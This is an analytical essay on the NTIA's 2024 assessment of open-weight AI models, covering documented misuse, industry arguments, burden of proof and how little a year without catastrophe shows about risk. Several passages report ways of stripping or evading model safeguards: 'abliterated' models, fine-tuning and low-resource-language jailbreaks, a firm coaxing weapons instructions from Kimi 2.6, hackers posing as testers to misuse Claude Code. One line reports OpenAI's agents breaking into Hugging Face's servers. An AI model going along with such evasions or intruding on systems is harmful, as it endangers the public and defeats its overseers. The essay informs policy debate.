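The incident does not establish marginal risk either. System administrators write short scripts for listing accounts, and closed models or ordinary web searches could have helped with this one. The most impressive results in NTIA's notes came from closed models, which hacked websites without human feedback in an experiment by Fang and colleagues. NTIA also quoted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected that, in the near term, any limited help with finding and exploiting software flaws would go to attackers who were already capable.

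### Sexual images and the size limit

NTIA was much less tentative about the sexual images that people were already making of children and non-consenting adults. It found that the availability of open models for this purpose increased marginal risk over both closed models and existing technologies, although the report is better known for saying that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient.

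Before generative AI, synthetic images of child abuse were mostly unrealistic, for example in the style of cartoons, and a convincing fake of a real person took skill and a lot of time. Open image models removed much of that difficulty, and researchers had documented significant increases in such images since the models appeared. NTIA singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5, which other developers had built into apps and whose training data included known images of child abuse. Thorn, a charity that works against the sexual abuse of children, told NTIA that this was "a harm occurring today" and that children were using such images to bully other children. NTIA worried that the volume would overwhelm the police and online platforms' moderators. Closed models had also been misused, and one produced the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024.

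Almost none of this misuse involved a dual-use foundation model. Capable image models need far fewer parameters than capable language models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, less than a tenth of NTIA's minimum for such a model, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion that NTIA mentioned has 3 billion. The order's examples of dangerous tasks also do not include sexual abuse.

NTIA acknowledged that the size limit was a limitation of the report and that its discussion of harms to society extrapolated from models that did not meet the size criterion. It also expected the number of parameters needed for any given ability to keep falling. It did not explain how the size limit affected the record of misuse. The record for open-weight models of every size included a serious and growing harm with many victims, while the record for models large enough to meet the order's definition contained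 one specific crime, the Llama 2 incident, and some more general concerns. In July 2024, the claim that there was hardly any documented misuse was therefore nearly true of open dual-use foundation models but far from true of open models in general.

### Deepfakes, propaganda and military use

Other harms were less thoroughly documented. NTIA reported that campaigners in India had used open models to make synthetic videos that addressed voters by name. By some accounts, the videos did not cause the confusion people had feared, and politicians used the technology largely to reach people in their own languages. NTIA also cited a fake video from 2022 in which Ukraine's President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms, and a faked recording of President Biden that told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A closed voice-cloning program produced the Biden recording.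 Here too, most of the capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA first wrote that open models had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, and then that current ones might not make political deepfakes substantially worse, given what closed models could already do.

NTIA wrote that there was evidence of people already using open models, including language models, to create disinformation. The endnote to that sentence quotes only a comment from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, that "nefarious actors" *can* obtain the models and *potentially* misuse them. That comment is about what might happen, so it does not establish that people were already doing this, though they may have been.

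NTIA also wrote that some foreign actors were already experimenting with AI for military and intelligence purposes, and that Chinese developers had used the design of Meta's Llama models to train their own models. It said the marginal risk of open models for military research was unknown. Whether any of this counts as misuse depends on one's view of the government involved, and none of it was an attack.

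As of July 2024, no catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had been documented, but people had used them to abuse children and adults, to make political fakes, and probably to steal account information.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Since then it has become much easier to obtain a model without safeguards. Gade and colleagues had to do the fine-tuning themselves when they removed the safety features from Llama 2-Chat in 2023. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face now returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The term describes models that someone has altered so that they stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version.

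The 8,000 listings show that a malicious user no longer needs any skill to remove a model's safeguards, since somebody else has already done it. They don't measure how often such models are misused. Many of the listings may be variants of the same few models, and people have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

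Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By Mindgard's account, the model then produced material on bombs, chemical weapons and assassinations, and continued to produce more without further prompting. Moonshot did not respond to Mindgard or to CBS News.

This was a demonstration by a security company, not a malicious use, and it did not measure uplift. CBS News relayed Mindgard's description of the outputs without any independent test of whether the instructions would work, and nobody compared them with what a search engine would find. Mouton and colleagues had also found alarming outputs, such as a discussion of which pathogens would cause the most deaths, but judged that they mostly repeated public information. Kimi 2.6 is much stronger than any model from 2023, so the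 same may not be true of its outputs, but the demonstration does not show whether it is.

The most worrying actual use that CBS News described involved a closed model. Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. For open-weight models, the article describes the risk and how easily safeguards can be removed, but no attack that killed or injured anyone. The article is not a systematic count, and police and intelligence agencies may know of cases it leaves out. But none of the malicious uses of open-weight models described here, before or after July 2024, was catastrophic.

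## How companies and advocates argued from the record

NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed ones. Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, the main companies opposing restriction, argued that open weights add little to existing risk or that nobody had shown otherwise. Meta added that open release makes AI safer. The three companies' answers did not mention that nobody had caused a catastrophe with an open-weight model.

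### Which claims they made

GitHub (2024) stated most plainly that marginal risk is unproven, writing that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, though it limited this claim to "today". It did see some added risk from open weights in malicious use, because a person whom a closed provider's filters might stop can build on an open model instead. It thought this would mainly help individuals and non-state groups, since states could already train powerful models of their own. It saw no added risk in reckless use, in which people trust an AI system that they should not.

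The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) made the same claim, arguing that nobody had yet made an adequate case that "existing or imminent open models" add substantial risk compared with other technologies. It had also drafted a letter with Mozilla to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, dated 25 March 2024, which a range of civil society groups and academics signed. By the Center's summary, the letter warned that broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks" could sacrifice substantial benefits, leave critical safety problems unaddressed and undermine democratic values. The word "speculative" could refer to any of the three claims about missing evidence.

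Meta (2024) also argued from marginal risk, but it compared open models only with earlier technologies and closed models, not with models already released. Its example was phishing, which it said is older than language models and which these models can help to detect. Meta also wrote that responsible open release reduces the risks of foundation models, because outsiders find flaws that a closed developer's own staff would miss. This claim about the size of the risk needs its own evidence, and Meta offered users' reports of dozens of bugs and possible improvements since the release of Llama 2, which had led to changes in the next generation. These reports show that release helps developers to build better models, but they do not show how often people misuse the released copies. Meta also acknowledged that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches for it.

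Hugging Face (2024) was more specific about when open weights are dangerous. It wrote that models of any kind make a threat worse if they introduce a new form of attack, if they make attacks cheaper, and if the attackers could not have built a model for the purpose themselves. Open-weight models can be riskier than APIs when three more conditions hold:

- attackers need to fine-tune the model in ways that an API does not allow;
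- software can easily recognise the malicious output as malicious; and
- the closed model's safeguards withstand simple evasion.

The last two conditions are sound because a closed provider protects people only if it can recognise abuse and block it. Where it can do neither, publishing the weights removes little protection. Hugging Face also named non-consensual sexual imagery as the most serious and pressing risk of new foundation models. It argued that a restriction based on size would miss this harm, because the most worrying models fall well below the proposed thresholds and an organisation with moderate resources could train one from scratch.

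The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, summarised several other responses in one paragraph each in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. According to these summaries, the data company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks, so developers should be free to publish even the most advanced ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases its own models, called restrictions costly and of comparatively little benefit. Microsoft wanted policies that foster innovation and research, adjusted for particular risks when necessary. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, asked for regulation that supports both large firms with closed products and everyday developers who share open ones. None of these positions is a claim about missing evidence. Databricks conceded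 that there were marginal risks and weighed them against the benefits, while EleutherAI addressed what restrictions would achieve.

### The argument in steps

Most of the case from missing evidence fits the following outline:

1. The government should restrict open weights only if they add substantially to the risk that people already face from closed models and other technologies.
2. Anyone who wants a restriction must show that open weights add this much. Until somebody does, developers may publish.
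3. Nobody has shown it.
4. Therefore, the government should not restrict open weights now.

The conclusion depends on the burden of proof in the second premise, because missing evidence alone does not determine what the government should do in the meantime.

Most commenters left this premise unstated, though the Center for Democracy & Technology came close to stating it. It wrote that policymakers need meaningful evidence of the likelihood and severity of marginal risks before they act, because American government has traditionally faced limits on aggressive intervention where nobody has identified a particular risk, and these limits protect civil liberties and the advancement of science. It added that restrictions on open models might have to satisfy the First Amendment. According to the Open Source Initiative, the International Center for Law & Economics asked for "a solid evidentiary basis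 as a threshold for intervention", and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted decisions based on sound science rather than unsubstantiated concerns.

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A restriction takes something away from people immediately, and a developer could hardly prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do serious harm. But a government can lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless, while nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous one. This is why other commenters asked for precaution. In some other fields, such as medicine, the law requires the manufacturer to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. That system depends on regulators knowing what to test for, and in 2024 there was no agreed set of tests for AI models.

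The lack of tests also weakens the claim that nobody had shown added risk. GitHub told NTIA that methods for evaluating the dual-use risks that worried the government were not openly available, and that researchers had studied malicious use less than general ability. The people expected to prove the risk therefore often lacked the means to do so. Developers had the models before release and the money to test them, but expecting others to supply the proof gives developers no reason to look for evidence against their own products. The Center for Democracy & Technology instead blamed the quality of the existing research. It quoted a letter in which the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee complained that the AI safety community's findings were often "self-referential" and lacked correction by subject experts. If so, this is a reason to doubt the alarming estimates,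 but not to think that the true risk is small.

Meta did not apply this burden of proof to itself. It wrote that not every model should be open and that it had sometimes withheld tools because it judged the risks too high. For Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sound, Meta published a demonstration and a research paper but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model, because people might use such tools to impersonate voices. It cited no case of anyone abusing Audiobox. The decision shows that Meta regarded a plausible route to harm as sufficient reason to withhold a model, though a company can consistently hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants the law to impose.

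### What restrictions would cost

The more people would lose from a restriction, the more reasonable it is to demand strong evidence for it, so commenters spent much of their space on the benefits of open-weight models.

The argument about research is the strongest of these. Anyone with a model's weights can examine its internal workings, whereas outsiders can test a closed model only by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited a study of prejudice against speakers of African American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI's API revealed the probabilities of only the five most likely next words or word fragments. More than 300 researchers had also signed an open letter complaining that AI companies suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some kinds of testing. Hugging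 Face added that providers can change a closed model at any time, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce a result. Much of this research concerns safety, so restricting open weights could also slow the work that would show whether they are dangerous.

The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that training costs push the market for closed models towards concentration, and that small firms depend heavily on free models they can adapt. The largest figures commenters cited were for open-source software, not AI. The Center cited an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open-source software, and Hugging Face cited an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users and cost a little over $4 billion to supply. These figures make it plausible that open models will be valuable, but the Center itself cautioned that AI may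 not have the same effects as open-source software.

Most of the benefits that commenters could document came from models that were already public. Meta, for example, said that tens of thousands of entrepreneurs and start-ups were using Llama 2 by September 2023. These benefits are a good argument against a sweeping restriction, but a weaker one against a restriction on only the most capable future models, because those firms could keep using the models they already had.

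### What restrictions would achieve

Opponents also argued that restrictions would not do much good, because closed models misbehave too and other countries would release their own.

The Center for Democracy & Technology cited studies in which researchers got past the safeguards of closed models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely undid the safeguards of both. Even fine-tuning on ordinary data made the closed model noticeably more likely to give harmful answers. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API on 340 examples and reported a 95% success rate in undermining its safeguards. Other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Hmong.

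These results show that the safeguards on the closed models of 2023 were weak, which narrows the gap between open and closed models but does not eliminate it. After the fake images of Taylor Swift spread, Microsoft adjusted the filters on the image generator that had produced them, and the Center acknowledged this as a real difference from open models. The argument also reduces the marginal risk of open weights only by raising the estimated risk of closed ones, so it could equally support regulating both. It depends, too, on closed developers not improving their safeguards, because by Hugging Face's own conditions, open weights become riskier relative to APIs as the safeguards on APIs become harder to evade.

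Meta added that closed weights might become public through theft, leaks or "extraction" attacks, in which someone reconstructs a model from its outputs. It cited the March 2024 arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. This is a fair warning against relying on secrecy alone, but a thief has good reason to keep stolen weights private, and a copy held by a spy agency poses different risks from copies that anyone can download.

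GitHub and Meta argued against unilateral restrictions on both security and economic grounds. GitHub wrote that restrictions in one country would not stop criminals from using models released elsewhere, and that cybercriminals often operate across borders. Meta pointed to strong models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba and from the United Arab Emirates, and warned that American restrictions would let others take the lead with models that might not reflect American values. When NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta answered that the most severe would be American restrictions that other countries did not match.

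These two points are in tension. If foreign open models are as good as American ones, an American restriction does little for safety, but the country also has no lead to lose. If American models are ahead, a restriction does the country more harm, but it also keeps attackers from getting something they could not get elsewhere. Baidu had not published the weights of Ernie 4.0, one of Meta's examples. The Chinese models' results in OpenAI's biology tests suggest that the security half of the argument has become stronger since 2024.

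The Center for Data Innovation (2024) went furthest, arguing that restrictions on open models would be "ultimately ineffective at addressing risk" while slowing innovation and reducing competition. It compared open models to encryption, which governments had also tried to control. This argument does not depend on the record of misuse, because if restrictions cannot work, documented harm would be no reason to impose them.

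### OpenAI's different default

OpenAI (2024) agreed with the opponents about the evidence. It wrote that there was not yet sufficient evidence about catastrophic risks from more advanced systems, and that it could neither rule them out nor be certain they were imminent. It also argued that no uplift had been measured, a claim the other companies made little use of in their comments. It cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which had found no significant marginal risk.

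OpenAI's account of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is the clearest example in these comments of a decision based on the absence of misuse. OpenAI was not sure whether people would use the model for purposes such as phishing, so it released versions of it in stages and assessed the effects after each one. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full weights. The absence of significant misuse was informative because OpenAI was looking for it and because the earlier versions were from the same family as the full model. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead, because it could not predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to adjust access.

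OpenAI disagreed with the opponents about the default, proposing that anyone developing an open or closed model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess whether it could contribute to a catastrophe and, if the risk is high, put safeguards in place before release. It exempted cheaper models because their risk appeared low and testing could take up a substantial part of a small developer's budget. Developers of open-weight models would also have to test what an attacker could turn the model into, for example by fine-tuning it. If a model turned out to pose severe risks, OpenAI suggested strengthening society's defenses before releasing it, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access or improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

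This requires developers of the most expensive models to look for danger, but not to prove that there is none. It avoids the main weakness of the opponents' burden of proof, since the people best placed to find the evidence would have to look for it. But it leaves the judgement to the developer. OpenAI did not ask the government to restrict open weights, and it praised the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach.

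OpenAI had a commercial interest in the debate, since it sold access to closed models. According to the Open Source Initiative, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. The same caution applies to companies that favored open models, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing them, and Meta wanted developers around the world to build on its models.

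### What NTIA accepted

NTIA accepted most of the opponents' argument, including the marginal-risk test and the burden of proof, and for the time being it recommended what they wanted.

NTIA accepted only some of the commenters' arguments. Its finding on sexual imagery agrees with Hugging Face's ranking of the dangers. But it also wrote that there are "significantly fewer model-based safeguards for open-weight models overall", so it did not treat the failures of closed models as proof that open and closed models are equally safe. It also did not accept that restrictions would never be appropriate, and listed them among the steps the government might take if its monitoring revealed a danger.

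Few commenters argued from the evidence that open models should never be restricted. GitHub qualified its position with "today" and the Center for Democracy & Technology with "not yet", and both expected further research. The arguments that would rule out restrictions permanently came from commenters who thought restrictions futile, like the Center for Data Innovation, or who wanted even the most advanced models left open, like Databricks. NTIA kept restrictions available, in effect rejecting the argument that they were futile.

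### How advocates read the report

NTIA's advice pleased the groups that had argued for openness, and some of them described it as more favourable than it was. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had submitted a comment, wrote on the day of publication that NTIA had found insufficient evidence to justify restrictions, which was true but left out the half of the finding about the future. It also wrote that the government would do the monitoring "without restricting the publication or dissemination of model weights", when NTIA had proposed monitoring partly to learn whether to restrict them. Nick Garcia, its senior policy counsel, added that the marginal risks of open models were not well supported by existing evidence, and made no exception for sexual imagery. He did praise NTIA for preparing the government to adapt to new risks, so the statement was one-sided but not wrong about the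 overall direction of the advice.

The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024) is closer to what NTIA wrote. Prem Trivedi, the institute's policy director, reported that evidence of marginal risk was still uncertain and that NTIA wanted the government to monitor actively and respond quickly. NTIA had found the case for restrictions unproven and defaulted to not restricting the models. But Trivedi also wrote that it had concluded restrictions "are not currently warranted", which suggests that it had examined the case for them and rejected it.

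The technology news site The Decoder covered this point better than either group, reporting that NTIA's programme of gathering and evaluating evidence could lead to restrictions on weights if warranted, and that the balance of benefits and drawbacks could change over time. NTIA's own press release had made it easy to come away with the more favourable reading.

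## What the absence of a catastrophe can and cannot show

Several groups urged caution although nobody had documented a catastrophe. In *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university centre that studies pandemics and biological weapons, conceded that the language models of the time did not seem to help people much in planning biological attacks, but asked the government to prepare for a "reasonable probability" that future open models would. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), asking the government to better predict when highly capable AI would arrive and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Seger and colleagues had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*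 (2023) that the risks of releasing some models of the near future might outweigh the benefits.

NTIA cited all of these critics, but mostly for other points. It quoted the Johns Hopkins Center agreeing that marginal risk matters, and the Center for AI Policy for an estimate of how far open models were behind closed ones. It quoted the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, only for the remark that openness comes in degrees. It cited Seger and colleagues on how easily users can get around safeguards. NTIA accepted much of what the critics said, but it did not answer their arguments about the future one by one.

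### How much one year can show

In a simple model where catastrophes involving open-weight models happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the probability that none happens in *t* years is exp(−*rt*). At a rate of one a year, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is exp(−1), or about 37%.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, about 1.03 years later. At a constant rate of *r* catastrophes a year, the chance of none in that period is exp(−1.03*r*). This chance is below 5% only if *r* is above about 2.9, so at the 95% confidence level the record excluded only rates far higher than these critics had suggested. The choice of starting date makes little difference. Counting from March 2023, when an earlier Meta model, LLaMA, leaked, lowers the limit only to about 2.1. If nobody has caused a catastrophe by early October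 2026, the limit counted from Llama 2 is about 0.9 a year.

The table shows how likely an empty record would be at several assumed rates.

| Assumed rate of catastrophes | No catastrophe from July 2023 to July 2024 | No catastrophe from July 2023 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 36% | 4% |
| One in 2 years | 60% | 20% |
| One in 10 years | 90% | 72% |
| One in 100 years | 99% | 97% |

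An average of one catastrophe every ten years would be alarming, since it gives a better than even chance of at least one within seven years. But even at that rate, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in the first year. Someone who thought in July 2023 that the annual rate was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 should have lowered the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 48% after a year without a catastrophe. If there were still none by October 2026, it would be about 43%. Lowering it to 10% would take more than 24 years without a catastrophe.

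These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the actual rates, and they are probably not constant. But the figures show why critics could accept that no catastrophic misuse had been documented and still be almost as worried as before.

The record is even less informative about marginal risk, which is how much open weights increase the rate of catastrophe. Catastrophic biological attacks were extremely rare before language models existed. Suppose the chance of one was 2% a year and open weights doubled it to 4%. The probability of a year without an attack would fall from about 98% to 96%, a difference no one could detect from a few years of history.

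The absence of a documented catastrophe is still evidence against the most alarming claims. If downloading a model had been enough to let any determined person kill thousands, attacks should have been frequent, and a year or two without one would have been surprising. Opponents of restriction can fairly cite the record against anyone who made such a claim. Neither the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security nor the Center for AI Policy made it in its recommendations, and both were mainly concerned with models that did not yet exist.

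### Stronger models than the record covers

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the abilities of current open models a "poor proxy" for those of models in the near and medium future. It gave three reasons why the studies that found no significant uplift offered little reassurance.

The first was the speed of improvement. Closed models such as GPT-4 had rapidly improved at tasks relevant to biological weapons, including designing experiments, and open models were behind but also improving quickly. The Center pointed out that in OpenAI's own study, experts with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers on all five measures of planning a biological attack, although none of the differences was statistically significant. It took this as a hint that later models might help people plan such an attack. This evidence is weak because the same participants produced all five results,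 so they are not independent, but it is more consistent with a small benefit than with none.

The second was a gap in the research. None of the studies had tested a language model deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature. None had examined what people could do by combining language models with biological design tools, although language models could already help users operate these tools, for instance to design proteins that bind to the coronavirus spike protein. The Center also knew of no published study of how much the design tools themselves would help someone develop a weapon. These omissions were important because open weights make it easy to combine and retrain models.

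The third was that the practical obstacles might be shrinking too. Machines were doing a growing share of laboratory work, researchers could rent time on some of them remotely, and language models had shown some ability to direct laboratory robots. If machines can do more of the handling, an attacker needs less practical skill, and good information matters more. That weakens the reassurance NTIA drew from the difficulty of producing a pathogen.

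NTIA conceded that its review provided little information about future releases, and it called extrapolating from current abilities too difficult. If that is right, the models of 2024 cannot be used to predict whether later models will be dangerous or safe.

Open-weight models have changed a great deal since Llama 2. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns software, not weapons. But Llama 2 could not have come close to that performance, so the absence of catastrophes in its first year is weak evidence about what people could do with Kimi K3.

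The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful because models are improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of catastrophes doubles every year. The early part of the record is then weak evidence about the current rate, because the risk was lowest at the time. If there has been no catastrophe by October 2026, the 95% upper limit on the current rate is about 2.3 a year, compared with 0.9 if the rate had been constant. The limit would never fall below about 2.1, however long the record stayed empty, because the latest year would always carry about as much risk as all earlier years combined.

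A model's abilities are only one factor in how often attacks happen. NTIA named others, including how easily people can get the materials for a weapon, whether they have any incentive to use them, and the laws against such weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that making a competent plan is quite different from having the skills or resources to carry it out. Better models do not directly change how many people want to kill thousands of others, and a long history with very few biological attacks is some evidence that not many do. Unlike evidence about what models can do, this evidence does not go out of date with each release.

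How much stronger models would raise the risk therefore depends largely on why attacks have been so rare. They will probably make a modest difference if the main reason is that hardly anyone wants to carry out an attack, but they could make a large one if some people want to and lack the skill. Both explanations are consistent with the history of attacks and with the absence of documented catastrophic misuse.

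### Attempts that nobody saw

People would notice an attack that killed thousands, but they might not learn that a model had helped the attacker, or which model it was. After a disease outbreak, investigators might first have to establish that it was not natural. They would then have to identify the attacker and, if the model ran on the attacker's own machine, find traces of it there. The developer of a closed model might have a record of the attacker's conversations with it. The absence of documented cases is therefore slightly less reassuring for open models than for closed ones.

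Failed attempts and early preparations are much easier to miss than successful attacks. But the absence of successful attacks means little without knowing how many people tried, and nobody knows that number for open-weight models. If 300 people had seriously tried to cause a catastrophe with an open model and all had failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below about 1% per attempt. If only three had tried and failed, the same calculation would rule out only chances above 63%. If nobody had tried, the record would contain no information about how easy it is to succeed.

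The developers of closed models can see some of the attempts to misuse their own systems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases before it stopped them. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be testing an organisation's defences. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts, and informed the victims and the authorities. This was espionage rather than a catastrophe, but it became public because Anthropic could monitor how its tool was being used.

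CBS News reports that Anthropic could discover the biological misuse it disclosed in September 2026 partly because its models run on a closed system that it oversees, and that it used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no one could have noticed the misuse from their conversations, banned them or learned from what they tried. The disclosure does not establish that anyone was close to building a weapon, since the activity was of a kind that "could support" such work, but it does make it harder to believe that nobody is interested in this kind of misuse.

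The difference in visibility can badly distort a comparison of reported cases. Suppose 100 people misuse closed models and 100 misuse open ones in equally serious ways. The developers of the closed models notice 30 of their 100, and the police independently find three in each group. The public record would contain about 32 cases with closed models and three with open ones. The real proportions are unknown, but any reasonable guess would produce a gap in the same direction.

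After OpenAI caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT, NTIA remarked that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones are available. The hackers show that this can happen, but cases OpenAI found on its own systems cannot show how many others chose open models. OpenAI had instead taken the case as an argument for closed weights, a view NTIA reported in an endnote.

The hackers also had a good reason to prefer ChatGPT, since its models were better than any open-weight model at the time. As open models catch up, that advantage shrinks, but the risk of being discovered on a closed model remains. Attackers who read that Anthropic reports its users to the authorities have a new reason to run an open model themselves, so that no provider can report them. Past misuse of closed models may therefore be a poor guide to what attackers will do next.

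Opponents of restriction can still use these cases as evidence. Attackers are often careless, and many will use whatever is most convenient, even when a company is watching. If serious attempts were common, closed developers should have been catching a good number of them, so their reports are indirect evidence about malicious interest in general. This evidence would be most useful if developers published how many accounts they reviewed for signs of biological misuse, how many they banned and how serious the cases were, because nobody can estimate a rate from single disclosures. The companies also choose what to disclose, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has a commercial interest in people understanding the advantages of oversight.

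Open models also allow some visibility into their use. NTIA noted that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, which gives the authorities somebody to contact. This may help for the strongest open models, which are too large for an ordinary computer. But a company that rents out machines does not normally read what its customers type into a model, so this oversight is much weaker than a closed developer's.

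### Releases that nobody can undo

Critics also point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas a government can lift a restriction later. NTIA accepted this, and added that once some open-weight model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability entirely from the models in circulation.

This gives a reason to wait, and a rough calculation shows how strong it is. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *d* the probability that a year's delay would reveal the danger in time, *H* the harm from releasing the model if it is dangerous, and *B* the benefits lost through the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *B*. If *p* is 1%, *d* is 50% and *H* is $1 trillion, waiting is worthwhile as long as the lost benefits are less than $5 billion. Irreversibility increases *H*, because if developers could recall a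 model after the first sign of trouble, *H* would include only the harm done before the recall.

The null record enters this calculation only through *p*, and one quiet year should barely change it. People who accept the record can therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about the other three quantities. Defenders of open release have arguments about all of them:

- The harm that one release adds is small if a foreign developer will soon publish something equally capable.
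- A delay reveals nothing unless somebody uses the time to test the model, and outsiders do much of their testing on models whose weights they can download.
- The benefits are large, and losing them also costs lives if the models would have sped up medical research or strengthened defences against attacks.

Some benefits lost to restrictions may also be impossible to recover, which weakens the contrast between reversible restrictions and irreversible releases. NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and talent to countries with looser rules. Lifting the restrictions would not necessarily bring that investment and talent back.

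The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security agreed that open models let independent experts examine how a model works. It added that developers could instead give safety experts access to closed systems. This would allow testing before release, but outside researchers would need the company's permission, and opponents of restriction had good evidence that companies do not always grant it.

Developers also have options between full release and none, such as releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They can learn more from an absence of misuse under such a scheme, but if the early stages give no access to the weights, they still can't learn from it what people will do once they can modify the weights.

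The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they have strong evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives, and it may be too late to reduce it. Open weights are an especially hard case because the most direct evidence comes from what people do with a model after its release. A ban would also limit the evidence if, as NTIA objected, it cut off research.

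The dilemma is less severe when the evidence does not have to come from harm. Developers can test a closed model before they decide whether to publish its weights, and the 2025 report described frameworks that would require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. But a test can substitute for experience only if it resembles what attackers would do, which for an open model includes fine-tuning it and combining it with other tools. The research gaps that the Johns Hopkins Center identified in 2024 concerned these methods.

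### What a needless restriction would cost

If the feared catastrophe is never going to happen, every restriction on open weights does only harm. Defenders of open release are right that critics often give this possibility too little attention, because nobody sees the products or discoveries that restrictions prevent. Their absence biases the record in favor of restriction, whereas the bias in the record of misuse favors open release.

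Besides the effects on research and competition, NTIA described several less obvious harms from restricting open weights. Businesses use open models to detect cyberattacks without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and security teams need to imitate the tools their attackers have. If most products depend on a few closed models, one flaw can affect all of them at once. If some countries ban open weights and others do not, the countries with bans will have to block the websites that host the weights, which would divide the Internet further. If developing countries cannot get American open models, they may build on models from rivals of the United States.

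The argument that open weights help defenders has become more prominent. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. The signatories did not rely on an absence of harm, and acknowledged that the models have "real and distinct risks". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. The evidence NTIA cited gives some support to both views. Researchers found a jailbreak for Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers can search open models for such methods and use them on closed ones, but defenders can also search for them and warn the developers of closed models.

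The Center for Data Innovation's comparison of open models with encryption is reasonable for the drawbacks of control but less helpful for the risks. Encryption mainly hides what criminals do, whereas the worry about models is that they will give people abilities they would not otherwise have.

How much these costs weigh against precaution depends on the restriction. A ban on all large open models would impose most of them. NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions might cost less, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for targeted ones because it agreed that openness has significant benefits. It wanted to give priority to two dangers:

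- AI that makes it substantially easier or faster to bring back dangerous extinct viruses, or viruses that now exist only in laboratories, and that could start a pandemic; and
- AI that makes it substantially easier or faster to create new or enhanced biological agents that could do so.

The Center thought that the Department of Commerce could use its control over exports for this purpose. It asked the government to consider whether narrow controls on models with such abilities might be justified in the future, not to impose an immediate ban. NTIA also wanted to keep restrictions available for certain classes of future models, so the two positions were closer than the labels "precaution" and "openness" suggest. They differed mainly on how specific the government should be in advance. The Center named the abilities it feared, while NTIA left others to work out which risks to watch and how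 much risk was too much.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

Defenders of open release can also object that no evidence could refute some warnings, such as "A future open model may enable a catastrophe." This warning always refers to the next model, so no number of harmless releases can contradict it, and on its own it would justify withholding every model indefinitely. If it holds whatever happens, it also doesn't help in choosing which models to restrict.

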